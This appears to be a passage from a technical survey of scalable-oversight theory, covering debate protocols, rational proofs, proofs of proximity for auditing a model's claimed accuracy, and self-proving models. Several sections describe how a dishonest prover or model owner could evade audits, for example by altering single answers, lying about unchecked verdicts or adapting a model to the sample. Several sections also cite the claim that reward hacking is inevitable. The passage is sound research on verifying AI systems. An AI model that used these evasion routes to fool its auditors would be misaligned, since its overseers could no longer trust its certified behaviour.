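The PSPACE result in the last column needs many more coins. In the version where both debaters see everything, they choose the moves of a computation that runs for *t* steps, and the refuter writes out the computation's full state, in *t* symbols, after each step. The judge can't store a whole state, so it picks a random position and, for every step, compares three neighbouring symbols there with the three in the same place in the next state. A false step gets past the judge with probability at most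 (*t* − 1)/*t*, so the debaters have to repeat the whole computation many times while the judge checks a new position each time. For *t* = 1,000 and an error of 1%, the protocol needs 5,000 repetitions of up to a million symbols each. The judge may therefore have to read five billion symbols, which takes very little memory but more attention than any person could give.

The judge's coin flips have to stay secret. Demirci and Say point out that an earlier theorem by Condon implies a judge with logarithmic memory can decide only problems in NP if both debaters can see the flips. The refuter's hidden messages have the same effect as secret coin flips, because in both cases the prover has to commit without knowing what the judge will check.

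### Two arguments about five facts

Economists have studied judges who are short of time. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, treat a debate as a way for an uninformed judge to get information from two informed people who want opposite decisions. In one of their examples, two friends argue before a third, the judge, about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day. The judge wants to choose the channel that is better on most days, but has time to hear only two reports. Both debaters know all five reports, but each can cite only those that favour his side and can't misquote them.

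There are 32 possible combinations of reports, and Glazer and Rubinstein count the ones in which the judge ends up with the wrong channel. If only one debater speaks and wins by citing any two favourable reports, the judge makes ten mistakes, one for each case in which the speaker has exactly two. Better rules make fewer:

| Format | A best rule | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One debater cites two reports | He wins if both are from Monday to Wednesday, or if they are Thursday's and Friday's | 4 |
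| Both cite one report at the same time | The first debater wins unless the other cites a neighbouring day (Friday and Monday count as neighbours) | 5 |
| One cites a report, then the other replies with one | The second debater wins only with certain replies | 3 |

The five mistakes in the second row are an average, because in ten of the cases each side wins half the time. For the third row, the rule is:

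| First debater cites | Second debater wins only with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose the first debater argues for channel A. He wins by citing Monday if A was better on both Monday and Tuesday, because his opponent then can't cite Tuesday in reply. The judge wrongly chooses A if A was better only on Monday and Tuesday or only on Wednesday and Thursday. The judge wrongly chooses B if A was better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because the second debater then has a winning reply to each of the three.

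Under this rule, the judge learns more from a reply than the report it cites. Suppose the first debater cites Monday and the second replies with Wednesday. A reply of Tuesday would have won, so the judge can infer that A was better on Tuesday too. He now knows of two days for A and one for B, and Thursday and Friday could each go either way, so A has the majority in three cases out of four. A reply of Thursday would be even weaker. In the strategies that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, a debater without a winning reply cites the first day in his favour, so the judge can infer from "Thursday" that A was also better on Tuesday and Wednesday, which gives A the majority. The reports for Wednesday and Thursday would be equally good evidence for channel B if the judge heard either on its own.

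The outcome also depends on who speaks first. If the first debater cites Monday and the second cites Wednesday, the first wins. He also wins if he cites Wednesday and the second cites Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has this odd feature. In an optimal rule, two of the five opening arguments have one winning reply each and the other three have at most two, so there are at most eight winning replies. Five days form ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither argument is a winning reply to the other.

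They also asked students at Tel Aviv University which reply they would choose. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday was a better answer to Tuesday than Thursday was. Another question described a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals, in which the opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. Half of a group of 38 would have replied with evidence from Manila, and no more than 21% chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of a separate group of 62 chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that these students weren't reasoning badly, because a listener with little time does well to treat a distant reply as a sign that the speaker had no closer one. The surveys were small, and both authors call for more experiments.

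A judge would have trouble using the optimal rule, because it is an arbitrary list that the debaters would also have to know. Glazer and Rubinstein think real rules have to be easy to put into words. If the judge of the debate about capitals can only distinguish the Far East from everywhere else, the best rule with a reply makes seven mistakes. He would then do better to hear one speaker present two cities from the same group, which keeps the number of mistakes at four.

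The judge makes mistakes in this model only because the debaters may not make claims without evidence. If they may, a simple form of cross-examination lets the judge decide all 32 cases correctly after hearing at most one report. The first debater names three days on which he says A was better, and his opponent wins only by producing a report for one of those days that favours B.

### One speaker and one check

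Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, remove the opponent and let the speaker lie. A job applicant describes his performance in two earlier jobs to an employer, who has time to question only one of his former bosses. The employer wants to hire him only if he did well in both jobs, and can punish him for lying only by turning him down.

There is a limit to how well any rule can work. Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. Whatever the applicant who did well in both says, the other two can say too. If the employer responds by rejecting without a check, he wrongly rejects the good applicant. If he checks one job, he wrongly accepts the applicant who did well only in that job. The probabilities of a mistake for the three applicants therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle,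 after the shape that the three cases make in a grid. If the four possible records are equally common, the employer is wrong about at least a quarter of applicants, and he could match that minimum by hiring nobody.

When there are two facts and the judge can check only one, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Let δ be the probability that the speaker deserves a "yes". A judge who always refuses is wrong with probability δ. A judge who checks one of the two facts at random, and accepts if the speaker told the truth about it, never refuses a deserving speaker. An undeserving speaker has to lie about at least one fact, and the check catches this at least half the time, so this judge is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is at most 1/3.

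Whether the judge should check at random depends on the question. Suppose an applicant's score in each job is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer wants applicants whose scores add up to at least 1. If he always asks about the first job and hires anyone who scored at least 1/2 there, he is wrong a quarter of the time. If he lets the applicant choose a job and requires a score of at least 2/3 in it, he is wrong a sixth of the time, and no random rule does better. Random checking does help a judge who wants to release a suspect only if two testimonies contradict each other, and who can investigate only one witness. Neither testimony is informative by itself. If each has ten equally likely versions, a random check leads to an average of five mistakes across the 100 combinations, while the best rule without chance leads to nine.

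In another of their examples, there are three facts, and the speaker deserves a "yes" if at least two are in his favour. The judge asks him to name two favourable facts, checks one of them at random, and says "yes" if it is in his favour. A speaker with only one favourable fact therefore wrongly gets a "yes" half the time. This happens in three of the eight possible combinations of facts, so the expected number of mistakes across the eight is 1.5, and no rule does better. An opponent who knew the facts could prevent these mistakes by telling the judge which of the two to check.

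Unlike the judge with little memory, the employer can't reduce his error as far as he likes by starting again with new coin tosses, because the total number of facts he can check is limited. But he doesn't have to commit to his rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are two facts and finitely many types of speaker, some optimal rule is credible, meaning that, given how speakers respond to it, the employer has no reason to depart from it after hearing the message. Such a rule needs no randomness beyond a single toss of a fair coin.

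### Paying the prover for the right answer

A paid prover may have a reason to tell the truth even if nobody checks what he says. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaces the malicious prover with one who wants only to maximise his expected payment. In its main example, the verifier wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ ways of setting a formula's *n* yes-or-no variables make the formula true. As far as anyone knows, finding this number is well beyond a polynomial-time verifier.

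The prover names a number *y*, which amounts to claiming that a random setting makes the formula true with probability *q* = *y*/2ⁿ. The verifier picks one setting at random, evaluates the formula, and pays

- 2*q* − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² + 1 if the formula comes out true;
- 2(1 − *q*) − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² + 1 if it comes out false.

This payment rule is a version of Brier's scoring rule, which people also use to reward forecasters for honest probabilities, shifted so that the payment is never negative. Suppose a formula with three variables is true for six of the eight settings. An honest prover says six, so *q* = 0.75. He receives $1.875 if the sampled setting makes the formula true and $0.875 if it doesn't, an average of $1.625. If he says eight, he receives $2 or nothing, an average of $1.50. If he says five, the average is about $1.594. In general, a prover who claims *q* when the true fraction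 is *p* loses 2(*p* − *q*)² on average, so he maximizes his average payment by telling the truth.

A rational proof therefore needs only one message for any problem of counting solutions that a computer can recognise in polynomial time. The prover has to count the solutions, but he needs no further work to prove the result. An ordinary proof in a single message can't even show that a formula has no solutions, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With polynomially many messages, rational proofs lose this advantage. Azar and Micali prove that they then reach exactly PSPACE, as ordinary interactive proofs do.

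All of this depends on the prover's motives. The verifier has evaluated the formula at a single point and has no evidence that *y* is right. A prover who can't count the solutions does best by reporting his own estimate, and the verifier can't tell it from an exact count. The incentive can also be tiny. An answer that is off by one costs the prover 2/4ⁿ dollars on average, which for 20 variables is less than two trillionths of a dollar. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* raises this objection, and adds that a weak client may be unable to do even the polynomial-time work that many of these protocols require of the verifier. Chen, McCauley and Singh extend the model to several provers in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*.

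The incentive can become expensive in the thousand-clause contract. Suppose the client uses this formula to pay the drafter for stating how many clauses are bad, and the lawyer reads one clause at random. If one clause is bad and the drafter says none are, his average payment is two millionths of a dollar lower than if he had told the truth. If hiding the clause is worth $1,000 to him, the client would have to multiply every payment by 500 million to offset that gain, and an honest drafter would collect about a billion dollars.

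### Agents who want to agree

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, assumes there is no conflict of interest and asks how much cooperative agents, human and artificial, must communicate before they agree. There are *N* agents and *M* objectives, with *D* possible task states for each objective. The agents exchange messages until their estimates for every objective are within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. Aumann's agreement theorem says that rational agents must agree if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates. Aaronson (2005) worked out how much communication approximate agreement requires. Nayebi drops the assumption that the agents start from the same beliefs.

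He proves that the agents need at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, however clever they are. He also gives a procedure that succeeds within the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For five agents and ten objectives, with agreement to within a thousandth at 90% probability, the lower bound is about 2,500 bits, which would fit in a short paragraph. The upper bound is 250*D* plus about 8 quadrillion messages. Both figures leave out constant factors, and the communication actually needed could be anywhere between them.

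*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), presented at a conference of the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that aligning agents on a large number of tasks is "intractable" even if the agents have unlimited computing power. The general lower bound doesn't justify so strong a word. It implies only that a thousand times as many objectives require at least a thousand times as many bits. That growth is a burden, but it would usually count as feasible unless the number of objectives is itself exponential.

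The number of states, *D*, is a more serious difficulty. A task with only 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states. For some natural kinds of protocol, Nayebi's lower bounds grow with *D* as well, and if the agents have limited computing power and their messages contain noise, the time they need can grow exponentially with *D*. He also considers limited agents who must behave so much like perfectly rational ones that an unlimited observer couldn't tell them apart. These agents can eventually agree, but his method may take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

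These costs come from requiring the agents to agree about every objective. In a debate, the judge only has to reach the right verdict on one question and can remain ignorant of nearly everything the debaters know. Nayebi's lower bound is therefore compatible with the logarithmic bounds on debate query complexity. He assumes that the agents cooperate, which makes the lower bound more convincing, since hostile agents are unlikely to agree sooner. But this assumption also means that the upper bound guarantees nothing if an agent lies.

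In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi argues that when the state space is large, agents who learn from a limited number of samples will rarely come across the unusual states in which a system does great harm. He infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", where reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective while doing something the designers didn't want. He recommends that overseers concentrate on the situations where safety is most at stake instead of spreading their attention evenly. To do this, they need some way of knowing beforehand which situations those are.

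## Certifying a model's behaviour without examining all of it

In a debate, the opponent shows the judge where to look. A client with a single prover has no opponent to do this, and questioning the prover can't give him certainty about an input he doesn't read in full.

Suppose the lawyer reads ten clauses of the thousand-clause contract while questioning the drafter, and accepts a good contract two-thirds of the time. If a randomly chosen clause is replaced with a bad one, the drafter can still answer every question as an honest drafter of the original contract would. Unless the lawyer reads the new clause, he sees the same clauses and hears the same answers as before, so he reaches the same decision. He reads the new clause at most 1% of the time, and therefore accepts the bad contract more than 65% of the time. To lower that rate to a third, he would have to read at least 334 clauses,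 however many questions he asked. Shamir's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because its verifier reads the whole input and reduces only the computation it does.

### Close to correct

Theorists get around this problem by asking for less. In a proof of proximity, the verifier has to reject only inputs that are far from having the claimed property. The distance is the smallest fraction of positions that one would have to change to give the input the property. Couteau and colleagues trace the idea to Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld in 2004, and credit Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson with developing the concept in 2013. Their own definition has two thresholds, a smaller one ε_c and a larger one ε_f:

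- Completeness: if the input is within ε_c of having the property, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the input is further than ε_f from having the property, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The definition guarantees nothing for inputs between the thresholds. The difference ε_f − ε_c is the tolerance gap, written *g*. Chen and colleagues, who apply proofs of proximity to human answers, use a stricter version in which ε_c is zero and the honest prover always succeeds.

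This doesn't help the client with the contract, because a contract with one bad clause is only 0.1% away from a good one. To rule out a single bad clause, he would need ε_f below 0.001, and the lawyer would again have to read a large part of the document. The guarantee becomes exact if someone the verifier trusts first encodes the input with an error-correcting code, because an encoded input that is close to a correct one must then be correct. But whoever encodes the input has to read all of it.

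Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson proved that proofs of proximity exist for every property computable by a shallow circuit, one whose depth grows no faster than a power of log *n*. For an input of *n* bits, the verifier reads roughly 1/ε_f bits and exchanges roughly ε_f*n* bits with the prover, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. If the input has a million bits and ε_f is 0.001, both numbers are around a thousand. The verifier can exchange fewer bits by lowering the threshold ε_f, but it must then read more. At 0.0001, it reads about 10,000 bits and exchanges about 100, so the product stays close to *n*. Rothblum and Rothblum later reduced the extra factors to powers of log *n*, in what Chen and colleagues call the best-known construction.

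The prover helps only if the verifier could not do as well alone. According to *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020), one of the most fundamental questions about proofs of proximity is whether checking a proof can take far fewer queries than testing the input without one.

### Auditing a claimed rate

Proofs of proximity suit claims about averages much better than claims about contracts. A model's results on a test can be written as a list with one entry for every input it might receive, 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. If all inputs are equally likely, the claim "90% of outputs pass" means that 90% of the entries are 1. The distance between the real list and the nearest list that fits the claim is the difference between the real pass rate and 90%. When inputs are not equally likely, Couteau and colleagues use the same difference in rates to measure distance.

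The motivating example is a company that wants a certificate of its model's accuracy or harmlessness, perhaps to sell access to the model. Judging an output may take an expert's time. The company should do most of the judging, since it stands to gain from a good result and has more resources than the auditor. But the auditor has no reason to trust the company.

Suppose the owner claims that 90% of a model's answers are correct, with ε_c at one percentage point and ε_f at three. The auditor should usually accept if the real rate is between 89% and 91%, and reject if it is below 87% or above 93%, so an owner who claims too little also fails. The tolerance gap *g* is 0.02. The auditor has to judge on the order of 1/*g* = 50 outputs and the owner on the order of 1/*g*² = 2,500, ignoring constant factors.

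A simple spot-check protocol achieves this:

1. The auditor draws a sample of inputs, on the order of 1/*g*² of them, and sends it to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on every input, judges each output, and returns the list of verdicts.
3. The auditor rejects if the average of these verdicts is too far from the claimed rate.
4. The auditor picks on the order of 1/*g* of the inputs at random, judges the outputs himself, and rejects if any verdict differs from the owner's.

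An owner with a bad model has to lie about enough outputs to make the average look right, which makes the lies easy to find. Suppose the owner claims 90% accuracy, but the true accuracy is just under 87%. In a large enough sample, the true share of correct answers will be within half a point of the true accuracy, so below 87.5%. If the auditor requires the reported average to be within 1.5 points of the claim, the owner must report at least 88.5%. At least one verdict in a hundred must therefore be false, so each spot check has at least a 1% chance of finding a false verdict, and 300 checks find one about 95% of the time.

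The constant factors are large. With the sample size that Couteau and colleagues use to keep the sampling error within half a point 95% of the time, the owner judges about 74,000 outputs and the auditor judges 300. An auditor working alone would need to judge about 18,000 outputs for a similar guarantee, by the same kind of calculation. The owner's help therefore cuts the auditor's judging by more than 98%, but the two together judge about four times as many outputs as the auditor would alone.

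The owner must send all the verdicts before learning which ones the auditor will check, just as Alice had to write down every gate's value before Bob named a gate.

The list of verdicts contains one bit for each input in the sample. Couteau and colleagues also give protocols with shorter messages, in which the owner starts by sending only the total number of passes. In a technique they adapt from *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023), the owner splits the total into a claim for each half of the sample. The auditor picks one half at random, the owner splits that half's total in the same way, and they repeat this until one output remains for the auditor to judge. This resembles the debate about the number of primes, except that Bob chose the half he knew to be wrong, while the auditor has to choose at random. If the owner's total is too high by 1% of the sample, a random path exposes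 him with a probability of at least 1%, so the auditor needs hundreds of paths where a debate needs one.

### What interaction can't save

Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of judgements in these protocols grows no faster than it has to. The auditor must judge on the order of 1/*g* outputs, because the owner of a bad model can respond as if he had a good one, and the auditor notices only if he judges an output on which the two models differ. The owner and auditor together must judge on the order of 1/*g*² outputs. If fewer were enough, the auditor could run the honest owner's part of the protocol himself and estimate the rate from a smaller sample than is statistically possible.

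These theorems establish how the required work grows, but they give little information about the actual amounts. With *g* at 0.02 and an error probability of a third, the constants in the proof guarantee only that the auditor must judge at least three outputs.

An honest owner must also accept some risk of failing the audit. If the claimed rate is well away from 0 and 1 and the thresholds are fixed, no protocol can always accept true claims unless the owner and auditor together examine a constant fraction of all possible inputs. A smaller sample might be unrepresentative, and neither of them could tell without examining more inputs.

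If the inputs come from real users, the auditor also has to collect on the order of 1/*g*² fresh inputs, and no amount of interaction reduces this number. The proof compares two groups of users, one where the model is right 89% of the time and one where it is right 85% of the time. In the second group, a dishonest owner can act exactly as an honest owner would in the first, inventing any data that the honest owner would have collected. The auditor can therefore tell the groups apart only from his own sample, and distinguishing two rates 2*g* apart takes on the order of 1/*g*² observations. For these rates and an error probability of 5%, the theorem gives a minimum of 100 inputs. The protocol above uses 74,000, but both numbers quadruple when *g* halves.

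The owner therefore saves the auditor the work of judging outputs, but not of collecting inputs. This saves a lot of work when the inputs are chatbot logs and doctors would have to judge the outputs. It saves much less when the auditor has to recruit a new patient for each input.

Artificial data removes the need to collect so much. If a public program turns random numbers into test inputs, the auditor can specify the whole sample by sending a short string of random bits. He runs the program only for the inputs he checks, on the order of 1/*g* of them. The random numbers can also come from a public source such as a lottery, provided that everyone fixes the model, the program and the tests before the draw. The owner then runs the model on the sample once, and any number of auditors can check the results. The sample grows much more slowly than the number of tests. At *g* = 0.02, Couteau and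 colleagues' formula gives about 74,000 inputs for one test and 134,000 for twenty. Each auditor still needs private random choices for his spot checks, since an owner who knew them in advance could lie about the inputs the auditor won't check.

The lower bound of 1/*g*² doesn't apply when the claimed rate is very close to 0 or 1. If the owner claims that the model never fails, the auditor can judge 150 random outputs without the owner's help and accept the claim if they all pass. A model that fails more than 2% of the time passes this test with probability below 5%.

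### When the owner and the auditor judge differently

In the spot-check protocol, a single mismatch proves that the owner lied, but not when the verdicts come from people, because two honest experts can disagree. Couteau and colleagues note that such disagreement is particularly common in evaluations of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness.

Each side is assumed to have a fixed way of scoring outputs between 0 and 1. The two scores may differ by any amount on a share ρ of the outputs, and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is therefore at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. For yes-or-no verdicts, γ is 0 and κ is the share of outputs on which the two sides may disagree.

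Suppose the owner and the auditor disagree about one output in 200, so κ is 0.005. The auditor now counts mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one, and accepts if they occur in no more than 1% of checks. Apart from sampling error, an honest owner's verdicts mismatch the auditor's in about 0.5% of checks. If the owner's claim is false by more than the tolerance, the mismatch rate is at least *g* − κ, which is 1.5%. The usable gap between these rates is *g* − 2κ = 0.01, down from *g* = 0.02.

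Writing η for the usable gap, the owner has to judge on the order of 1/η² outputs and the auditor on the order of *g*/η². At *g* = 0.02, the costs before constant factors are:

| Disagreement κ | Usable gap η | Auditor judges | Owner judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.0025 | 0.015 | 89 | 4,400 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.009 | 0.002 | 5,000 | 250,000 |

Disagreement about one output in 200 therefore quadruples the work of the audit. The constant factors also matter even more than before. For an error probability of 5%, the protocol, as Couteau and colleagues state it, requires the auditor to judge about 26,000 outputs and the owner about 1.75 million. An auditor working alone, with the same allowance for disagreement, would need to judge about 74,000. The owner does a huge amount of work to save the auditor about two-thirds of his. A more careful analysis might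 well improve these constants, but with the current ones, the protocol is hard to recommend at this level of disagreement.

Couteau and colleagues describe a variant for graded scores that ignores differences of up to γ. If the two sides always differ by at most 0.1 and the usable gap is 0.01, the leading term in the number of judgements the auditor needs falls from about 2,100 to 100.

No protocol for yes-or-no verdicts can work when *g* is less than 2κ, whatever resources the two sides have. If the auditor finds that 90% of answers are correct and κ is 0.005, the owner's experts might honestly have found 89.5% or 90.5%. Both rates fit everything the auditor can observe, so he can't certify the owner's rate more precisely than that one-point range. Couteau and colleagues used the language model Claude Fable 5.1 in writing the proofs of this result and the related lower bounds, then checked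 and refined the proofs themselves.

If two panels of experts disagreed about 5% of outputs, the protocol would need a tolerance gap of more than ten percentage points. A claim that a model is 95% harmless would mean little with that much tolerance. The auditor also has to know a limit on κ beforehand, because the protocol doesn't check it. The rate he certifies is the one the owner's experts would give, which may not be the one he cares about.

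### Fixed models and representative data

A certificate applies only to the model that the auditor examined. An owner who can change the model after learning which inputs are in the sample can adjust it to do well on them, and the proof then no longer guarantees anything. Couteau and colleagues leave this problem to other research, some of which uses cryptography to limit what a dishonest owner can change. Even an honest update requires a new audit. A company that updates its model every few weeks would benefit from automatic tests, since expert judgements of the old model's outputs don't carry over to the new model's.

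The data must also resemble real use. Suppose that the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the artificial inputs and the real ones. The pass rate for real users can then differ from the certified one by up to τ. If τ is 0.01, this adds only one percentage point of uncertainty to the overall rate, but the error for a small group of users can be far larger. If a group makes up a share β of the artificial data, its own pass rate can be off by as much as 2τ/(β − τ). For a group with a 5% share, this is 50 percentage points, which makes the certificate worthless for that group. This is a practical concern because generated data often represents minorities poorly. The protocols don't measure τ, and estimating it may require a large sample of real data, which the auditor was trying to avoid collecting.

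Fairness tests depend on rates for particular groups. To check whether a model approves men and women at similar rates, for example, the auditor has to certify two numbers for each group: the group's share of the data, and the share of the data made up of its approved members. The smaller a group is, the more precise these numbers have to be.

### Whether a better model was possible

An audit of the claimed rate can confirm that a model is right 90% of the time without revealing whether a similar model could have managed 98%. PAC verification, which Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff published in 2021, addresses this second question. A client pays somebody to train a model and wants to know if the result is nearly as good as the training method allows. Formally, the error *L*(*h*) of the delivered model *h* must satisfy

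*L*(*h*) ≤ α · (the lowest error of any model in the class) + ε,

where the class might contain, say, all linear classifiers, and α and ε are agreed in advance.

The client can estimate *L*(*h*) without help by testing the model on a random sample. It is harder to show that no other model in the class does much better, which could require searching through all of them. In one version, the client has only random labelled examples, while the trainer can get the correct label for any input he chooses. The client asks the trainer for labels, choosing the questions so that he can check some answers against examples he already has. As in the spot-check protocol, the trainer does most of the work and can't tell which answers the client can check.

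*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such proofs and applies them to several classes of yes-or-no functions. The paper is motivated by modern models, whose training requires so much data and computation that nobody can repeat it just to check the result. But its protocols are for function classes that theorists study, which are much simpler than a language model.

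PAC verification doesn't guarantee that the model is good. If the best linear classifier for some task is wrong 39% of the time, a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time can pass. A client who intends to use the model would also want to know its error rate.

### Rare failures and single answers

A certified average gives little information about rare failures. Suppose an owner claims that 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the thresholds are one and three percentage points as before. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% would usually pass. If it gives ten million answers a day, 200,000 of them are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would have to judge about three million answers and find no harmful ones. The owner can't speed this up, because a dishonest owner would act as if there were no failures and the auditor would have to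 find one himself. People who want to misuse the chatbot will also search for inputs that make it fail, so those inputs may be much more common in use than in the audit data.

Cryptographers proved in 2025 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a filter that uses much less compute than the model can't reliably screen each input as it arrives.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, introduced the self-proving models mentioned earlier, which have to prove each answer to a verifier. A person writes the verifier for each task and proves that it rarely accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for the largest number that divides both 84 and 36, and the model answers 12. It can prove this with three equations: 84 = 7 × 12, 36 = 3 × 12, and 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. The first two show that 12 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number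 dividing both 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so it can't be larger than 12. The verifier only has to check the arithmetic, and no model can get it to accept a wrong answer.

Some verifiers accept a wrong answer with a small probability *s*. Amit and her co-authors call a model β-Self-Proving if it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β, for questions drawn from some distribution. At least β − *s* of its answers to such questions must then be correct. If a model proves 95% of its answers to a verifier with *s* = 1%, at least 94% are correct. When the model gives a wrong answer to an unusual question, the verifier still rejects it 99% of the time. The user is then left without an answer, but knows not to rely on the one the model gave.

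Training such a model requires more than making it accurate. Completeness requires that a perfectly honest prover can convince the verifier, but a trained model is only approximately honest, and even a small mistake in a proof can lead to rejection. Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate conversations that the verifier accepted. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model produces its own conversations and learns from those that the verifier accepts. Because this method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, they suggest starting with Transcript Learning.

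The first method requires examples of successful proofs. If the honest prover is efficient, as in a doubly efficient protocol, developers can run it to produce them. Otherwise they can sometimes work backwards from the proof to the question. For example, one way to prove that a large number *p* is prime uses the prime factors of *p* − 1, which are hard to find. Developers can instead choose the factors first, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime, which is much easier. Choosing 2, 3 and 5 gives 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, which is prime. Working backwards gives useful training data only if the resulting questions resemble those users will ask.

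Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning eventually produces a self-proving model, but their proof relies on simplifying assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy. They tested the methods on a simple arithmetic task. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers have since widely adopted, as an implementation of their second method. Its adoption shows that feedback from an automatic checker is useful in training. But the checker often just compares the model's answer with a known correct one, which a user with a new question doesn't have. A model trained this way can be very accurate without being able to prove anything to the user.

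Self-proving models require a verifier. Amit and colleagues' theory covers any task that has an interactive proof, such as arithmetic or formal mathematics. Whether a clause is fair or an answer is harmful depends on human judgement, so a self-proving model would have no verifier to check its proofs.

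## One prover, when the answer depends on human judgement

When a claim depends on human judgement, the checking program can consult a person, such as a lawyer. The method behind Shamir's theorem stops working when the program does this, so researchers have looked for conditions under which a single prover is still enough.

### Why Shamir's theorem doesn't carry over

The proof of the theorem turns logic into arithmetic, then checks the arithmetic at numbers that don't stand for true or false. Suppose the prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four settings of *x* and *y*. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial *x* + *y* − *xy* is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so the prover is claiming that the polynomial's four values add up to 3. Both parties calculate modulo 101, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The whole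 numbers from 0 to 100 with this arithmetic form a *finite field*.

1. The prover adds up the polynomial over the two values of *y* and sends the result as a formula in *x*, which is *x* + 1. The verifier checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The formula gives 6, so the prover now has to show that the polynomial with *x* = 5 adds up to 6 over the two values of *y*.
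3. The prover sends that polynomial, 5 − 4*y*. Its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 3. The formula gives −7, which is 94 modulo 101. The verifier works out *x* + *y* − *xy* at *x* = 5 and *y* = 3 for itself and gets the same number.

A prover that claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula gives the right value for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. If the verifier picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Its overall chance of escaping detection is at most 2/101. Each extra variable doubles the number of settings but adds only one round. Shamir's proof uses the same idea for PSPACE, with extra steps to keep the formulas short.

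Now suppose that *x* and *y* give the number of a clause, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and that *f*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the lawyer finds that clause acceptable. In the last step the verifier needs *f*(5, 3), but there is no such clause for the lawyer to read. Mathematically, the simplest polynomial that matches the lawyer's four real answers has the value

8*f*(0, 0) − 12*f*(0, 1) − 10*f*(1, 0) + 15*f*(1, 1)

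at that point. To calculate it, the verifier would need all four answers, and for a contract with a thousand clauses it would almost always need all thousand.

This is why the theorem doesn't relativise. If an oracle's answers are random, then with probability one some problem can be solved in polynomial memory with that oracle but has no interactive proof with a single prover. The theorem still holds if everyone can also query the oracle's polynomial extension, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, but a human can't supply the extension's values, such as *f*(5, 3).

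### Should every result have to relativise?

Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. A human overseer can be asked questions but can't be rewritten as a polynomial. Debate relativises because its judge only ever asks about real clauses, but it requires a second prover who is honest whenever the first one lies.

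The team offers this as a rule of thumb and accepts that other techniques may be suitable where a program can do the checking, as with self-proving models. A more general objection is that the random oracle standing in for a lawyer is less predictable than a real lawyer, who usually gives similar answers about similar clauses. Otherwise, no model could learn to predict those answers. A method that fails for random answers might therefore work for human ones. But nobody has a mathematical description of human judgement precise enough to use in such a proof, and a designer who relies on regularities in that judgement needs evidence that they hold when a prover is looking for exceptions. Guan and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have.

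A result can relativise and still not be sufficient for safety. An oracle shared by the prover and the verifier represents human intuition, but it leaves out anything the model can detect that people can't.

### One false answer in a thousand

Suppose a computation uses a lawyer's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs their parity. One false answer flips the output. A verifier who checks 50 of the answers with the lawyer has a 5% chance of finding the false one.

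Questioning the prover doesn't improve these odds, for the same reason as with the single bad clause in the previous section. A dishonest prover can pick one real answer at random, change it, and then follow the honest protocol for the altered list. If the real answers are random, nothing it sends reveals which answer it changed, so the verifier again has to ask at least 334 questions to reach the usual error probability of a third.

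This kind of cheating takes little more computing power than an honest proof, so the cryptographic methods that often help against provers with limited power don't prevent it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are random. A succinct argument is a proof that holds against provers with limited computing power and takes much less work to check than the computation itself. The theorem rules out a method that works for every computation with a random oracle, but leaves open whether there are methods for particular kinds of computation or for oracles with more structure.

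### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

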